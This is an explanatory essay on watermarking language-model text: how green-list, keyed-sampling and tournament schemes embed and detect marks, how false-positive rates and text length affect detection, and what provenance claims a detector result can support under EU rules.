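# Watermarking language-model text for provenance, accountability and regulation

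## What text watermarks are and what they are asked to prove

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, with no added symbols or labels. A secret number, called the watermark key, determines the pattern. Someone who has the key can run a program called a detector on a passage to find out how likely the pattern is to be there by chance. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted such a watermark. Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers (organisations that develop AI systems and offer them to others) to make the text their systems generate detectable by machine.

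Suppose someone finds a 200-token passage about psychology on a web page, with no author's name. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, a word or part of a word, and 200 of them make about 150 English words. The reader may only want to know whether a machine wrote the passage. A teacher who recognises it from a student's essay may want to know whether the student wrote it, and a company may want to know whether a rival has trained on its model's answers. All of them would look for the same kind of pattern in the text, but that pattern supports some of their conclusions far better than others.

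### How a key gets into the words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, but "overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance, and few readers would care which of them appears. Ordinarily, the software uses a random number to choose.

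A watermark changes where that random number comes from. The software feeds the key and the last few words into a fixed calculation. The result looks random without the key, but anyone who has the key can reproduce it exactly. The software then uses that result to choose between "overcast" and "grey". Since the preceding words keep changing, it does not consistently favour either word. Anthropic's analogy is a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays just as it would have, but someone who knows pi can later check the list of moves against it. Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if it leaves the probability of each output unchanged on average over keys.

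Another family of designs does shift the odds, by using the key to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each token and making the green tokens somewhat more likely. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, illustrates this with a paragraph about turtles. In the unmarked version, 51 of 91 tokens were green, close to the half expected by chance. In the marked version, 72 of 100 were green, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in 185,000 tries.

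Both designs can place the mark only where the model has a real choice of words, and the amount of choice is called entropy. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect it. Code and arithmetic carry little of the pattern for the same reason, as does a person's own draft when a model has corrected only the commas. But the model picks every word of a translation, so an essay that a person wrote in Portuguese and Claude translated into English carries Claude's mark.

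### Two ways to be wrong

A detector can report a mark in a passage that has none, which is a false positive, or miss a mark that is there, which is a false negative. A stricter test produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first, most often at 1% according to Puccetti, and then report the detection rate, which is the share of marked passages that the detector finds at that setting.

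OpenAI has published such figures for its own mark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, for psychology texts at a 1% target, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and about 95% of marked 400-token passages. If the passage on the web page came straight from a marked OpenAI model, the detector would still miss it about one time in five. The 17% in the article's title is the detection rate after a quarter of the words have been changed.

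How much a positive result means depends on how common marked text is among the texts being checked, which the detector cannot measure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 passages carry the mark. If the detector finds 8 of them and also flags about 10 of the 990 others, a flagged passage is more likely than not to be unmarked. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a much better detector, which has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. Run over a million documents of which one in a thousand is marked, it returns about 900 correct detections and 999 false ones. Large providers may therefore want false positive rates below one in a million, though their detectors would then miss more short passages.

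### From a proposal to a legal duty

People hid marks in text long before chatbots existed. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes schemes that encoded a message by swapping in synonyms or restructuring sentences. Changing a clause to the passive voice, for example, could stand for one symbol of the message. Such edits could damage the text's style or meaning. Language models offer a better opportunity because the software can add the mark as the words are being chosen.

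In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who once worked at OpenAI, proposed keying the random draw. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list method in 2023. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with SynthID-Text, which it tested on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text.

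By August 2024, OpenAI had a working method for watermarking text but had not released it. In an update that month to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company described the method as highly accurate and said it was still considering it alongside alternatives. It was cautious because translating the text or having another model reword it defeated the watermark, which made evasion trivial for anyone with bad intentions. It was also concerned that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

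OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to watermark ChatGPT's text. Willison (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of internal OpenAI documents, which describe two surveys from April 2023. People worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Willison concluded that with several good models on the market, watermarking only one would not stop cheats, and its maker would lose customers.

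The point about customers is much weaker now that EU law imposes the same duty on rivals in the European market. The point about cheats still holds, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's software. If the watermark is added by the software that samples the tokens, it is then easy to leave out.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new models would mark text worldwide. OpenAI began marking text for users in the EU in October, though it still calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to Ball (2026) in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. On that day Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection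 tools, according to Byrne (2026) in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*.

### Credentials, logs and classifiers

A watermark is one of several ways to find out where a text came from. Another is a content credential, a signed record of origin that software attaches to a file under an industry standard called C2PA. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the exact content, and nobody can forge the signature without the signer's private key, so OpenAI could write in 2024 that the method has no false positives. But the record is attached to the file, so whoever copied the psychology passage from a document into a web page left any credential behind.

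A provider can also log everything its models write and search the log for a close match to the passage. This requires no hidden pattern, and a log that stores user details can link the passage to an account. However, only the provider can run the search, and keeping every conversation conflicts with users' right under European data protection law to have theirs deleted. Puccetti considers that conflict harder to resolve than the problem of making different providers' logs work together.

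Classifiers, including commercial ones such as GPTZero and Pangram, use a text's style to estimate whether a machine wrote it, without a key or the provider's help. Some learn from large sets of labelled human and machine writing, and others measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Their great advantage is that they can be tried on text from any model, watermarked or not. Puccetti's review finds that they do well on curated test sets, worse in real use, and poorly on paraphrased text.

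Puccetti judges that none of these methods, including watermarks, meets all the demands of the EU law. If a watermark survives editing, someone can reverse the meaning of a passage and leave the provider's mark in place. Signed records resist this abuse but are very easy to lose. Using both adds only limited protection, because a forger can strip the signed record and then edit the watermarked text.

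### The claims people want to make

A detector's result is a number about a string of words. The claims that people try to build on it run roughly from those that need least beyond the mark to those that need most:

1. A machine helped write this. Readers, online platforms and regulators want to know it.
2. This provider's model helped write it. Journalists and researchers tracing a text want to show this, and a provider may want to show the opposite.
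3. This account requested it. The claim matters to a provider's own abuse team and to anyone investigating fraud or harassment.
4. This model was trained on our outputs. Companies that own models want to prove it against competitors.
5. This person broke a rule. Schools, journals, employers and courts have to decide it.

The claim that a machine helped looks the easiest to prove, and a positive result does support it, but a negative result shows almost nothing. Anthropic's key can only indicate whether Claude was partly responsible for a text, and Anthropic says the key cannot confirm human authorship or detect another company's model. To rule out machine help with the psychology passage, someone would have to try every provider's detector, and they still couldn't rule out models that leave no watermark. Puccetti sketches a central verifier that would pass a text to each participating provider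 in turn, but the false positives would add up. If ten independent detectors each had a 1% false positive rate, an unmarked passage would have nearly a 10% chance of triggering at least one.

"Helped" can also mean many things. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a mark may appear in human-written text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic later played down the proofreading case, explaining that a few corrections may not be enough to register, but accepted that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Drafts and a document's edit history can at least sometimes distinguish the two.

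If a watermark is used to name the provider, forgery becomes a concern. Forgery means making text pass as marked when the provider did not generate it, or did not generate it in that form. An outsider could alter a genuine passage, or might learn enough of the pattern from a model's outputs to imitate it. A match in the provider's logs would largely rule out both, but that evidence would come from the provider, which may have an interest in the answer. Phan and colleagues point out the same weakness in secret-key detection, where outside auditors have to rely on the provider's own interface or testimony.

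A yes-or-no watermark cannot show which account produced a text. Liu and colleagues distinguish such marks from multi-bit watermarks, which carry a message that could be an account number. Anthropic says that its mark contains nothing about users, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. The marks now in use can therefore trace the psychology passage only to a company, unless that company searches its logs. Even a successful search identifies only an account, which several people may share or a thief may have used, and the person who requested the text may not be the one who posted it.

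The claim about training doesn't fit neatly into this order, because a single passage can't support it. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and a model that learns from marked text can faintly reproduce the watermark's pattern in its own writing. Puccetti cites a 2024 experiment in which the trace was statistically significant when as little as 5% of the training data was marked. An owner can test thousands of the suspect model's outputs, so the statistical evidence may be stronger than for any of the other claims, provided the samples are independent enough. But as marked text spreads across the public web, a developer may train on a lot of it without intending to copy anyone. An accusation of theft therefore also needs evidence of how the developer got the data.

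Whether a person broke a rule is the question furthest from what a detector measures. If the psychology passage appears in a student's essay, the teacher has to know what the rule forbids, whether the student used the model in that way, and whether the detector was wrong. EU law exempts systems that only assist with standard editing from the marking duty, but Puccetti notes that it does not define assistance. In *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note to clients, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects that a watermark could become part of the evidence in a dispute over authorship, and it seems right to treat it as only part.

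In OpenAI's 2023 survey, 69% of ChatGPT users thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. The number of false accusations depends on how people use the results. Phan and colleagues argue that an internal flag, a public label, an enforcement action and a legal finding each need a different standard of evidence. A 1% false positive rate may be fine for choosing which web pages to review further. A university that tests 5,000 essays without watermarks at that rate should expect to wrongly flag about 50, each by an identifiable student.

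## How a watermark is embedded and tested

These claims all start from the detector's score, and its meaning depends on how the software embedded the mark. The three most important schemes are the green-list method, Scott Aaronson's keyed random numbers, and SynthID-Text's tournament sampling, which Claude's mark uses.

All three act at the last step of generation. The model gives each token a raw score, the logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into the probabilities used to draw the next token. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, a lecture for beginners, points out that the watermark is applied during this draw and doesn't change the model, so a provider can add it to an existing model without retraining.

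### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple, strict version. Before each token, the software puts the previous token through a hash, a fixed calculation whose result looks random. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then draws the next token only from the green half. Someone who writes without regard to the lists will use a red token about half the time. The chance of writing T tokens without a red one is therefore 1 in 2^T, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 tokens.

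The strict rule is easy to detect and bad for the text. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", and half the time the rule would forbid it. The version that people usually mean by "green list" only tilts the odds:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software hashes the key together with the preceding token or tokens, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
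3. With that generator, it places a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, on the green list and the rest on the red list.
4. It adds a bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws the next token.

A bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in many of their experiments, multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. But a red word that starts with a 99.9% chance is still chosen 99.3% of the time, even if every alternative is green.

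The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each position in the passage and counts how many tokens are green. If G is that count and T is the number of tokens, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, divided by the standard deviation of the count, which is the typical size of its chance variation. The psychology passage from the web page has 200 tokens, and half the vocabulary is green, so chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.24. Unmarked text would reach that score about once in 100,000 tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a mark when z is above 4, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

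Those chances come from the bell curve, which only approximates the distribution of green-token counts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that z-scores can produce more false positives than the formula predicts. Adding up the exact probabilities for 130 or more green tokens out of 200 gives about 1.3 in 100,000, compared with 1.1 from the bell curve. Even the exact sum is valid only if the software colours each token independently. The original scheme breaks that condition slightly because it fills the green list to a fixed size.

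Repeated phrases can make human writing look watermarked. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography written by a person gains a green token each time the full name appears, although all of those tokens depend on one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated sequence only once. Using more than one preceding token to make the lists also helps, since longer sequences recur less often. However, changing one word then changes the lists for several words after it, so editing weakens the watermark more.

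### Why the score depends on length and on choice

In the worked example, 65% of the tokens were green. If that share stays the same as the passage gets longer, z grows with the square root of the length, because the number of extra green tokens grows in proportion to the length while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A 100-token passage with 65 green tokens has a z of 3, and unwatermarked text would score at least that high about once in 740 tries. A 400-token passage with 260 green tokens has a z of 6, which unwatermarked text would reach about once in a billion tries.

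By the same arithmetic, a weaker watermark takes much more text to detect. If only 55% of the tokens are green, reaching a z of 4 takes 1,600 tokens instead of about 180, because a third of the excess of green tokens requires nine times as much text.

Fixed answers, computer code and formal proofs carry weak watermarks because so many of their tokens are forced. A forced token is green only as often as chance predicts, but it still counts toward T. In a 200-token piece of code, for example, the model might have a real choice at 40 positions and use green tokens at 32 of them. The other 160 positions would add about 80 green tokens by chance, for a total of 112 and a z of only 1.7. The 40 free positions alone would give a z of 3.8. In a proof, the model has some freedom in the connecting sentences and much less in the formulas.

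A detector can recover part of this loss by giving forced tokens less weight. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, does this with a small auxiliary model that estimates how much choice there was at each position. The detector then has to run a language model after all, though a much smaller one than the model that wrote the text.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published examples of successes and failures. A watermarked passage about the Bee Gees had a z-score of 12.7, while an ice hockey report full of dates and time zones reached only 2.4. For a sports article, the model reproduced a player's quotation from the human original almost word for word, both with and without the watermark, and the score was −1.1. No detector of this kind could have distinguished that output from the original, because the words were nearly the same.

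They also proved how many green tokens to expect. Their measure of choice, "spike entropy", adds up p/(1 + mp) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. It is lowest when one token has all the probability. If S is its average over a passage and α is e to the power δ, the expected number of green tokens is at least

γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

When every token is forced, the formula gives exactly γT green tokens, the number expected in unmarked text. For about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens from a small model, S averaged 0.807 and the formula gave a minimum average of 142 green tokens, while the actual average was 159.5. The formula is therefore conservative, but it quantifies how much the watermark depends on the model having a choice of tokens.

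### Aaronson's keyed random numbers

A green list changes the model's token probabilities at nearly every step. In November 2022, Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* how to avoid this by using a key to determine the random draw that picks each token. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had already built a working prototype.

The key, the last few tokens and a candidate token go into the calculation, and out comes a number R between 0 and 1. Every candidate gets its own R. The software then picks the candidate with the largest value of

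R^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7, their values come to about 0.31 and 0.41, so "grey" is next. If the key gives "grey" 0.6 instead, its value drops to 0.28 and "overcast" is next, although it still has the lower R. A likely word can get by with a middling number, and an unlikely one needs a number very close to 1.

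This formula preserves the probabilities exactly. It works as if each candidate had an alarm clock set to ring at a random time, with likelier candidates tending to ring sooner. If each clock's rate equals its candidate's probability, the clock for "overcast" rings first 60% of the time. The negative logarithm of R, divided by p, gives such a ringing time, and the candidate with the largest R^(1/p) is the one whose clock rings first.

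The detector recomputes R for each token in the passage and adds up −ln(1 − R). An R of 0.5 adds 0.7, and an R of 0.99 adds 4.6. In unmarked text, R is as likely to be low as high, and each token adds 1 on average. A 200-token passage should total about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high R values. A token chosen from two equally likely candidates adds 1.5 on average, and one chosen from four adds about 2.1. A token with no likely alternative still adds about 1 on average, as in unmarked text. Two hundred choices between two equally likely tokens would total about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

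The scheme works only if sampling involves some randomness for it to replace. Temperature controls how much variety the sampling allows. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the key cannot affect the choice. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the model must be able to give exponentially many different outputs to the same prompt.

That variety disappears once the key is fixed, however. The same prompt always produces the same answer, even if the user presses "regenerate". Sander and colleagues also describe loops, in which a recurring phrase leads to the same R values and therefore the same next word, so the text keeps repeating. Their watermark switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

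### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, also uses keyed numbers but keeps some of the ordinary randomness. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a series of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tokens then compete in a knockout tournament that uses one bit per round, or "layer".

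In a one-layer tournament, the software draws two tokens from the model's probabilities, and it may draw the same token twice. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and a random draw settles ties. In the earlier example, "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" has 40%. If only "overcast" has a 1, it loses only when both draws are "grey", which happens 16% of the time. If only "grey" has a 1, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time.

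| Bit for "overcast" | Bit for "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% |

With two layers, the software makes four draws, pairs them, and then pairs the two winners using a fresh set of bits. The number of draws doubles with each further layer, so 30 layers would require about a billion draws for every word, and nobody runs it that way. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a shortcut that produces the same odds directly. In each layer, the software multiplies a token's probability by 1 + g − r, where g is the token's bit and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. For "overcast" in the table's top row, the result is 0.6 × (1 + 1 − 0.6), or 0.84. The paper's experiments used 31 layers and made the bits from the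 four preceding tokens. Raschka also gives four for Claude, while Anthropic has written only of "a few words".

After the last layer, the software still draws the token with ordinary random numbers, so the same prompt can lead to different answers under the same key. *MirrorMark* (2026) finds this to be the tournament's main advantage over Aaronson's scheme. Each layer reduces the variety, however. Sander and colleagues varied the number of layers from 2 to 20, trading variety against signal strength, and found that their own two-key method gave a better trade-off. Both methods add little computing time. On a model with 27 billion parameters, where computing one token took about 62 milliseconds, the tournament added about 0.24 milliseconds and Meta's two-key method 0.07.

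To test a passage, the detector recomputes the bits of each token in it and averages them. For 200 tokens and 31 layers, that is 6,200 bits. About half of them will be 1 in unmarked text, and more than half in marked text. A 52.7% share of 1s would be as far from chance as 130 green tokens out of 200.

Later layers carry less signal because the earlier ones have already narrowed the choice. With "overcast" and "grey", the chosen word has a 1 in the first layer 62% of the time and a 1 in the second layer about 60.6% of the time. SynthID-Text can therefore give early layers more weight in the average. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes this as improving detection, but *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the weighted and plain averages perform almost equally well, especially at high temperatures.

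Google also proposed a Bayesian detector, which learns from examples of marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a passage carries the mark. Sander and colleagues decided against it because its estimates worsened sharply on kinds of text it had not trained on, and because there is no principled way to set its threshold so that, say, at most one unmarked document in 10,000 is flagged. A plain average may detect fewer marked passages, but a school or court can find out how often it should flag unmarked text.

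### What "distortion-free" guarantees

The table above also shows why the tournament leaves the overall odds alone. The four combinations of bits are equally likely, and the average of 84, 36, 60 and 60 is 60, the probability that "overcast" had to begin with. Written out, a sampling method is distortion-free for single tokens if

E[P(the method picks x)] = p(x)

for every token x, where E means the average over all the random values that the key might supply. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates Google's theorem that this holds for any number of layers. It holds for Aaronson's scheme as well, but not for green lists with a fixed bonus. If a word has a 90% chance, the bonus can take away far more of that than it can add, so the gains and losses don't cancel.

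The guarantee holds on average across keys. At any one step under a particular key, the watermark usually changes the token probabilities. Without these changes, it could not be detected.

Watermarking can also make text more repetitive when the same context recurs. Suppose each instruction in a recipe starts with the same four words. Each time, the key and those four words produce the same bits, which favour the same continuation. Each choice looks fair by itself, but the choices are no longer independent, so the recipe as a whole may be more repetitive than an unmarked one. A stronger condition prevents this by requiring the probability of the complete response to stay the same, on average over keys. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) used "distortion-free" for a guarantee about one whole response.

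SynthID-Text can meet the stronger condition through "repeated context masking". The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used in a response, and when one comes up again, it samples the next token normally, without a watermark. Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their tests because contexts of three or more tokens seldom repeat. That seems reasonable for essays but less so for tables, song lyrics or boilerplate contracts.

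A watermark can also make a provider's responses too similar to one another. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same weather report, and an unmarked model would write "overcast" for about 600 of them. If the key's bits favour that word after the words that precede it, one layer raises the number to about 840, and further layers may raise or lower it. Each report would look ordinary, and only someone who compared hundreds of them would notice the similarity.

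Masking can cover a fixed number of responses, K, and *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* restates a proof that the guarantee then extends to all K together. But the software has to store the contexts from all K responses, and more tokens go unmarked. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, note that preserving the distribution of a text exactly requires a key as long as the text. A provider that answers millions of people with one short key therefore can't promise exact preservation. It can promise that the mark doesn't favour particular words across different contexts, which is most of what matters to someone reading a single answer.

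### Does the mark make the writing worse?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks a watermark must make writing worse. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close in meaning but not identical, and he wants a model to choose the most precise word at every step. A watermark will sometimes raise the odds of a worse word and lower the odds of the model's best one, so he concludes, "It’s only a question of how much worse." 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* makes a similar complaint, that AI companies treat words as interchangeable.

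Gruber explains the technique as a green list and compares its odds to those of a crooked coin that lands on one side 51 times in 100. His objection has merit when applied to green lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a larger bonus makes the mark stronger but can also distort the text, which they measured by how improbable the words were according to a larger language model. The distortion is smallest where the model has no choice or where all words are equally good, and larger where one word is somewhat better than another, which is the case Gruber cares about.

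His argument is much weaker against Claude's mark, because he compares marked text with the output of a model that always picks its best word, and an unmarked Claude doesn't do that. If "overcast" has a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, ordinary sampling randomly picks "grey" four times in ten. The tournament picks "grey" at the same rate, averaged over the contexts in which the choice comes up. A reader who prefers "overcast" would therefore get the less preferred word equally often with or without the key.

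Software can choose the likeliest word every time, which is called greedy decoding. Raschka explains that most chatbots avoid it because people usually want some variation in the answers. Someone who agrees with Gruber might still prefer greedy decoding, which leaves no random choice in which to embed this kind of watermark. But that objection applies to sampling in general, and the likeliest word is not always the best one.

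Measurements are also needed because theory can't establish whether a particular company built its watermark correctly. Google compared user ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses in live use, according to the passage of the *Nature* paper that Gruber quotes. As a share of all such feedback, thumbs-up clicks differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down clicks by 0.02%, with the watermarked model very slightly better on both.

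Gruber replies that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for saying "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. That seems right. The test is good evidence that quality didn't decline enough to annoy people, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the prose became slightly flatter.

Side-by-side comparison can detect smaller differences in quality. Google also ran such a study, and according to Anthropic's summary, raters who compared marked with unmarked answers saw no difference in quality. Sander and colleagues followed Google's method to test Meta's mark, which builds on Aaronson's scheme. They generated a marked and an unmarked answer to each of 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three native-level speakers with postgraduate education judged each pair without knowing which answer had the mark. They preferred the marked answer in 643 cases and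 the unmarked one in 620. The other 4,737, or 79%, were ties.

A study can also fail to find a difference because it is too small. Sander and colleagues therefore tested whether any gap in preference was smaller than five percentage points. Overall it was, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.6 points against the watermark to 1.4 points in its favour, though the Arabic results alone narrowly missed the standard. The answers averaged only about 150 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about effects on longer prose, such as the rhythm of a novel's chapter.

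The same team ran a model with and without the mark on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and common sense. At the lower of two temperatures, the average score was 70.6% with or without the mark. On the two coding benchmarks, the marked model scored 71.2% and the unmarked one 73.6%. On one of them, every program that failed only with the mark was missing a line that imports a standard component. Repeating some of the benchmarks with different keys and random numbers changed the scores by about as much, so the drop may be noise, although a single unlucky token does the most harm in code.

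Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It gives no sample sizes, methods or figures, so the public case that Claude's text is unaffected depends on the mathematics and on Google's results with Gemini. Anthropic also warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that some older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings.

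Part of Gruber's complaint would still apply even with a perfect result. Claude's mark also goes into private conversations that only the user will read, and Gruber finds it offensive that anything other than his own needs influences the words he gets. A distortion-free mark barely reduces the quality of that user's text, but it doesn't benefit them either.

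## Telling whether a passage is machine-generated

Suppose the reader who found the 200-token psychology passage gets access to OpenAI's detector, which is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations. The reader only wants to know whether a machine wrote the passage. Before running the detector, the reader has to decide how many false positives to accept, because anyone who sees the score first can pick a threshold that gives the answer they hoped for.

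### Choosing a false positive rate

OpenAI reports detection rates for its watermark, textGrain, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, while researchers who compare watermarks often use 0.1%. At the stricter setting, a detector misses more marked text. On the z scale, about 1% of unmarked passages score above 2.33 and about 0.1% score above 3.09. If textGrain's scores follow the same bell curve, an 80% detection rate at the 1% setting means that marked 200-token passages score about 3.2 on average. At 0.1%, the detector would find only about 53% of them. For 400-token passages, the detection rate would fall from 95% to about 81%.

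The real false positive rate can also differ from the target. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), on the successor to Meta's earlier watermark, reports that no formula for the scores of unmarked text was exact in practice. The researchers scored 10,000 unmarked answers under ten different keys and set each threshold at the score that only one result in 1,000 exceeded. About 100 results were above each threshold, enough to make it reliable. Checking a rate of one in a million this way would take many millions of scores. The French company Mistral tries to avoid this problem by calculating an upper limit on the chance that unmarked text would score as high as the passage being tested. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, its detector does this with a method whose proofs have been checked by computer.

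A badly set threshold can do harm by flagging human writing as machine-generated. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version of SynthID-Text from a research toolkit on 184 paraphrased human texts that had never carried a watermark. The detector flagged 10 of them, or 5.4%, but with so few texts the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 10%. The result is weak evidence about Google's own detector, but it is a good reason to test any detector on unwatermarked texts of the same kind as the one in question, including paraphrased ones.

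### Checking the length and the subject

textGrain shows why the subject matters so much. It has an entropy budget, which is the share of the model's freedom of choice that the key may use up, averaged over keys. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's technical report, retells the report's example. After "The morning was", the model gives "warm" a 30% chance, "cold" 25%, and four other words the rest. The key sorts the six words into pairs: "warm" and "calm" have 40% between them, "cold" and "sunny" 35%, and "mild" and "bright" 25%. The key then shifts the odds of the three pairs to 4%, 69% and 27%. The software draws a pair at these new odds and a word within the pair at the old ones, and in the example it draws "cold".

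Averaged over all possible keys, the watermark's shifts in token probabilities cancel out, so it is distortion-free for single tokens. Some randomness remains under a fixed key, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. But when the next word is nearly forced, the watermark has almost no entropy to use. Rijo reports that OpenAI found detection rates "substantially lower" for mathematics than for psychology.

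Sander and colleagues at Meta measured the difference between subjects. They wrote their own version of textGrain, because OpenAI's code was not public, and tested it and other watermarks on an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. For prose, they used answers to questions from people who wanted something explained simply.

| Watermark | Tester | Text | Tokens | False positive rate | Marked texts found |
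|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | OpenAI | Psychology | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | Psychology | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | Meta | Simple explanations | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| SynthID-Text | Meta | Simple explanations | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | Meta | Short programs | 256 | 0.1% | 46% |
| SynthID-Text | Meta | Short programs | 256 | 0.1% | 50% |
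| textGrain, rebuilt | Meta | Competition mathematics | 2,048 | 0.1% | 38% |

The detector missed most of the mathematics answers, even with ten times as many tokens as the psychology passage. Mistral's own watermark did slightly better than the others on general text, with 91 to 95% of 256-token answers detected at a 0.1% target. This was again a company testing its own product.

Meta detected a larger share of the marked prose than OpenAI did, even at a threshold ten times as strict. One possible reason is that Meta tested a small model at a fairly high temperature. A stronger model may put more probability on a single next word, which leaves less room for the mark. Sander and colleagues warn that OpenAI's settings may differ from theirs. OpenAI's lower detection rates are the safer guide for a passage that might come from ChatGPT.

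Even those figures are averages over very different passages. If every passage carried an equally dense mark, increasing the length from 200 to 400 tokens would raise the average score from about 3.2 to 4.5, and the detector would find 98% of passages instead of 95%. In some passages, the model presumably has so little choice of words that extra length hardly helps detection.

Detection also depends on how the provider runs its model, which a reader can't see from the text. To save time, many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a drafted token, it draws a replacement. In one common arrangement, the replacement is watermarked with a second key, and the detector has to score every token without knowing which key was used. With this arrangement, the detection rate for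 200-token answers in Meta's test fell from 89% to 67% for textGrain and to 50% for SynthID-Text. OpenAI's own method brought textGrain back to 84%, but the model then produced 5% fewer tokens per round. TextSeal2 was designed to avoid this trade-off and stayed at 89%.

Detection also depends on the language of the text. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report, told China Science Daily that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). The method carries over, but the entropy budget has to be retuned. A detection rate measured on English psychology texts is therefore not much help in judging a Chinese one.

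### What editing does to the score

The rates above are for unedited text. For 400-token passages, 樊 reports that OpenAI's detection rate is 92% before editing, 66% after synonyms replace 10% of the words, and 17% after they replace 25%. The detector therefore misses about a third of passages with one word in ten replaced, though few people would consider them different texts.

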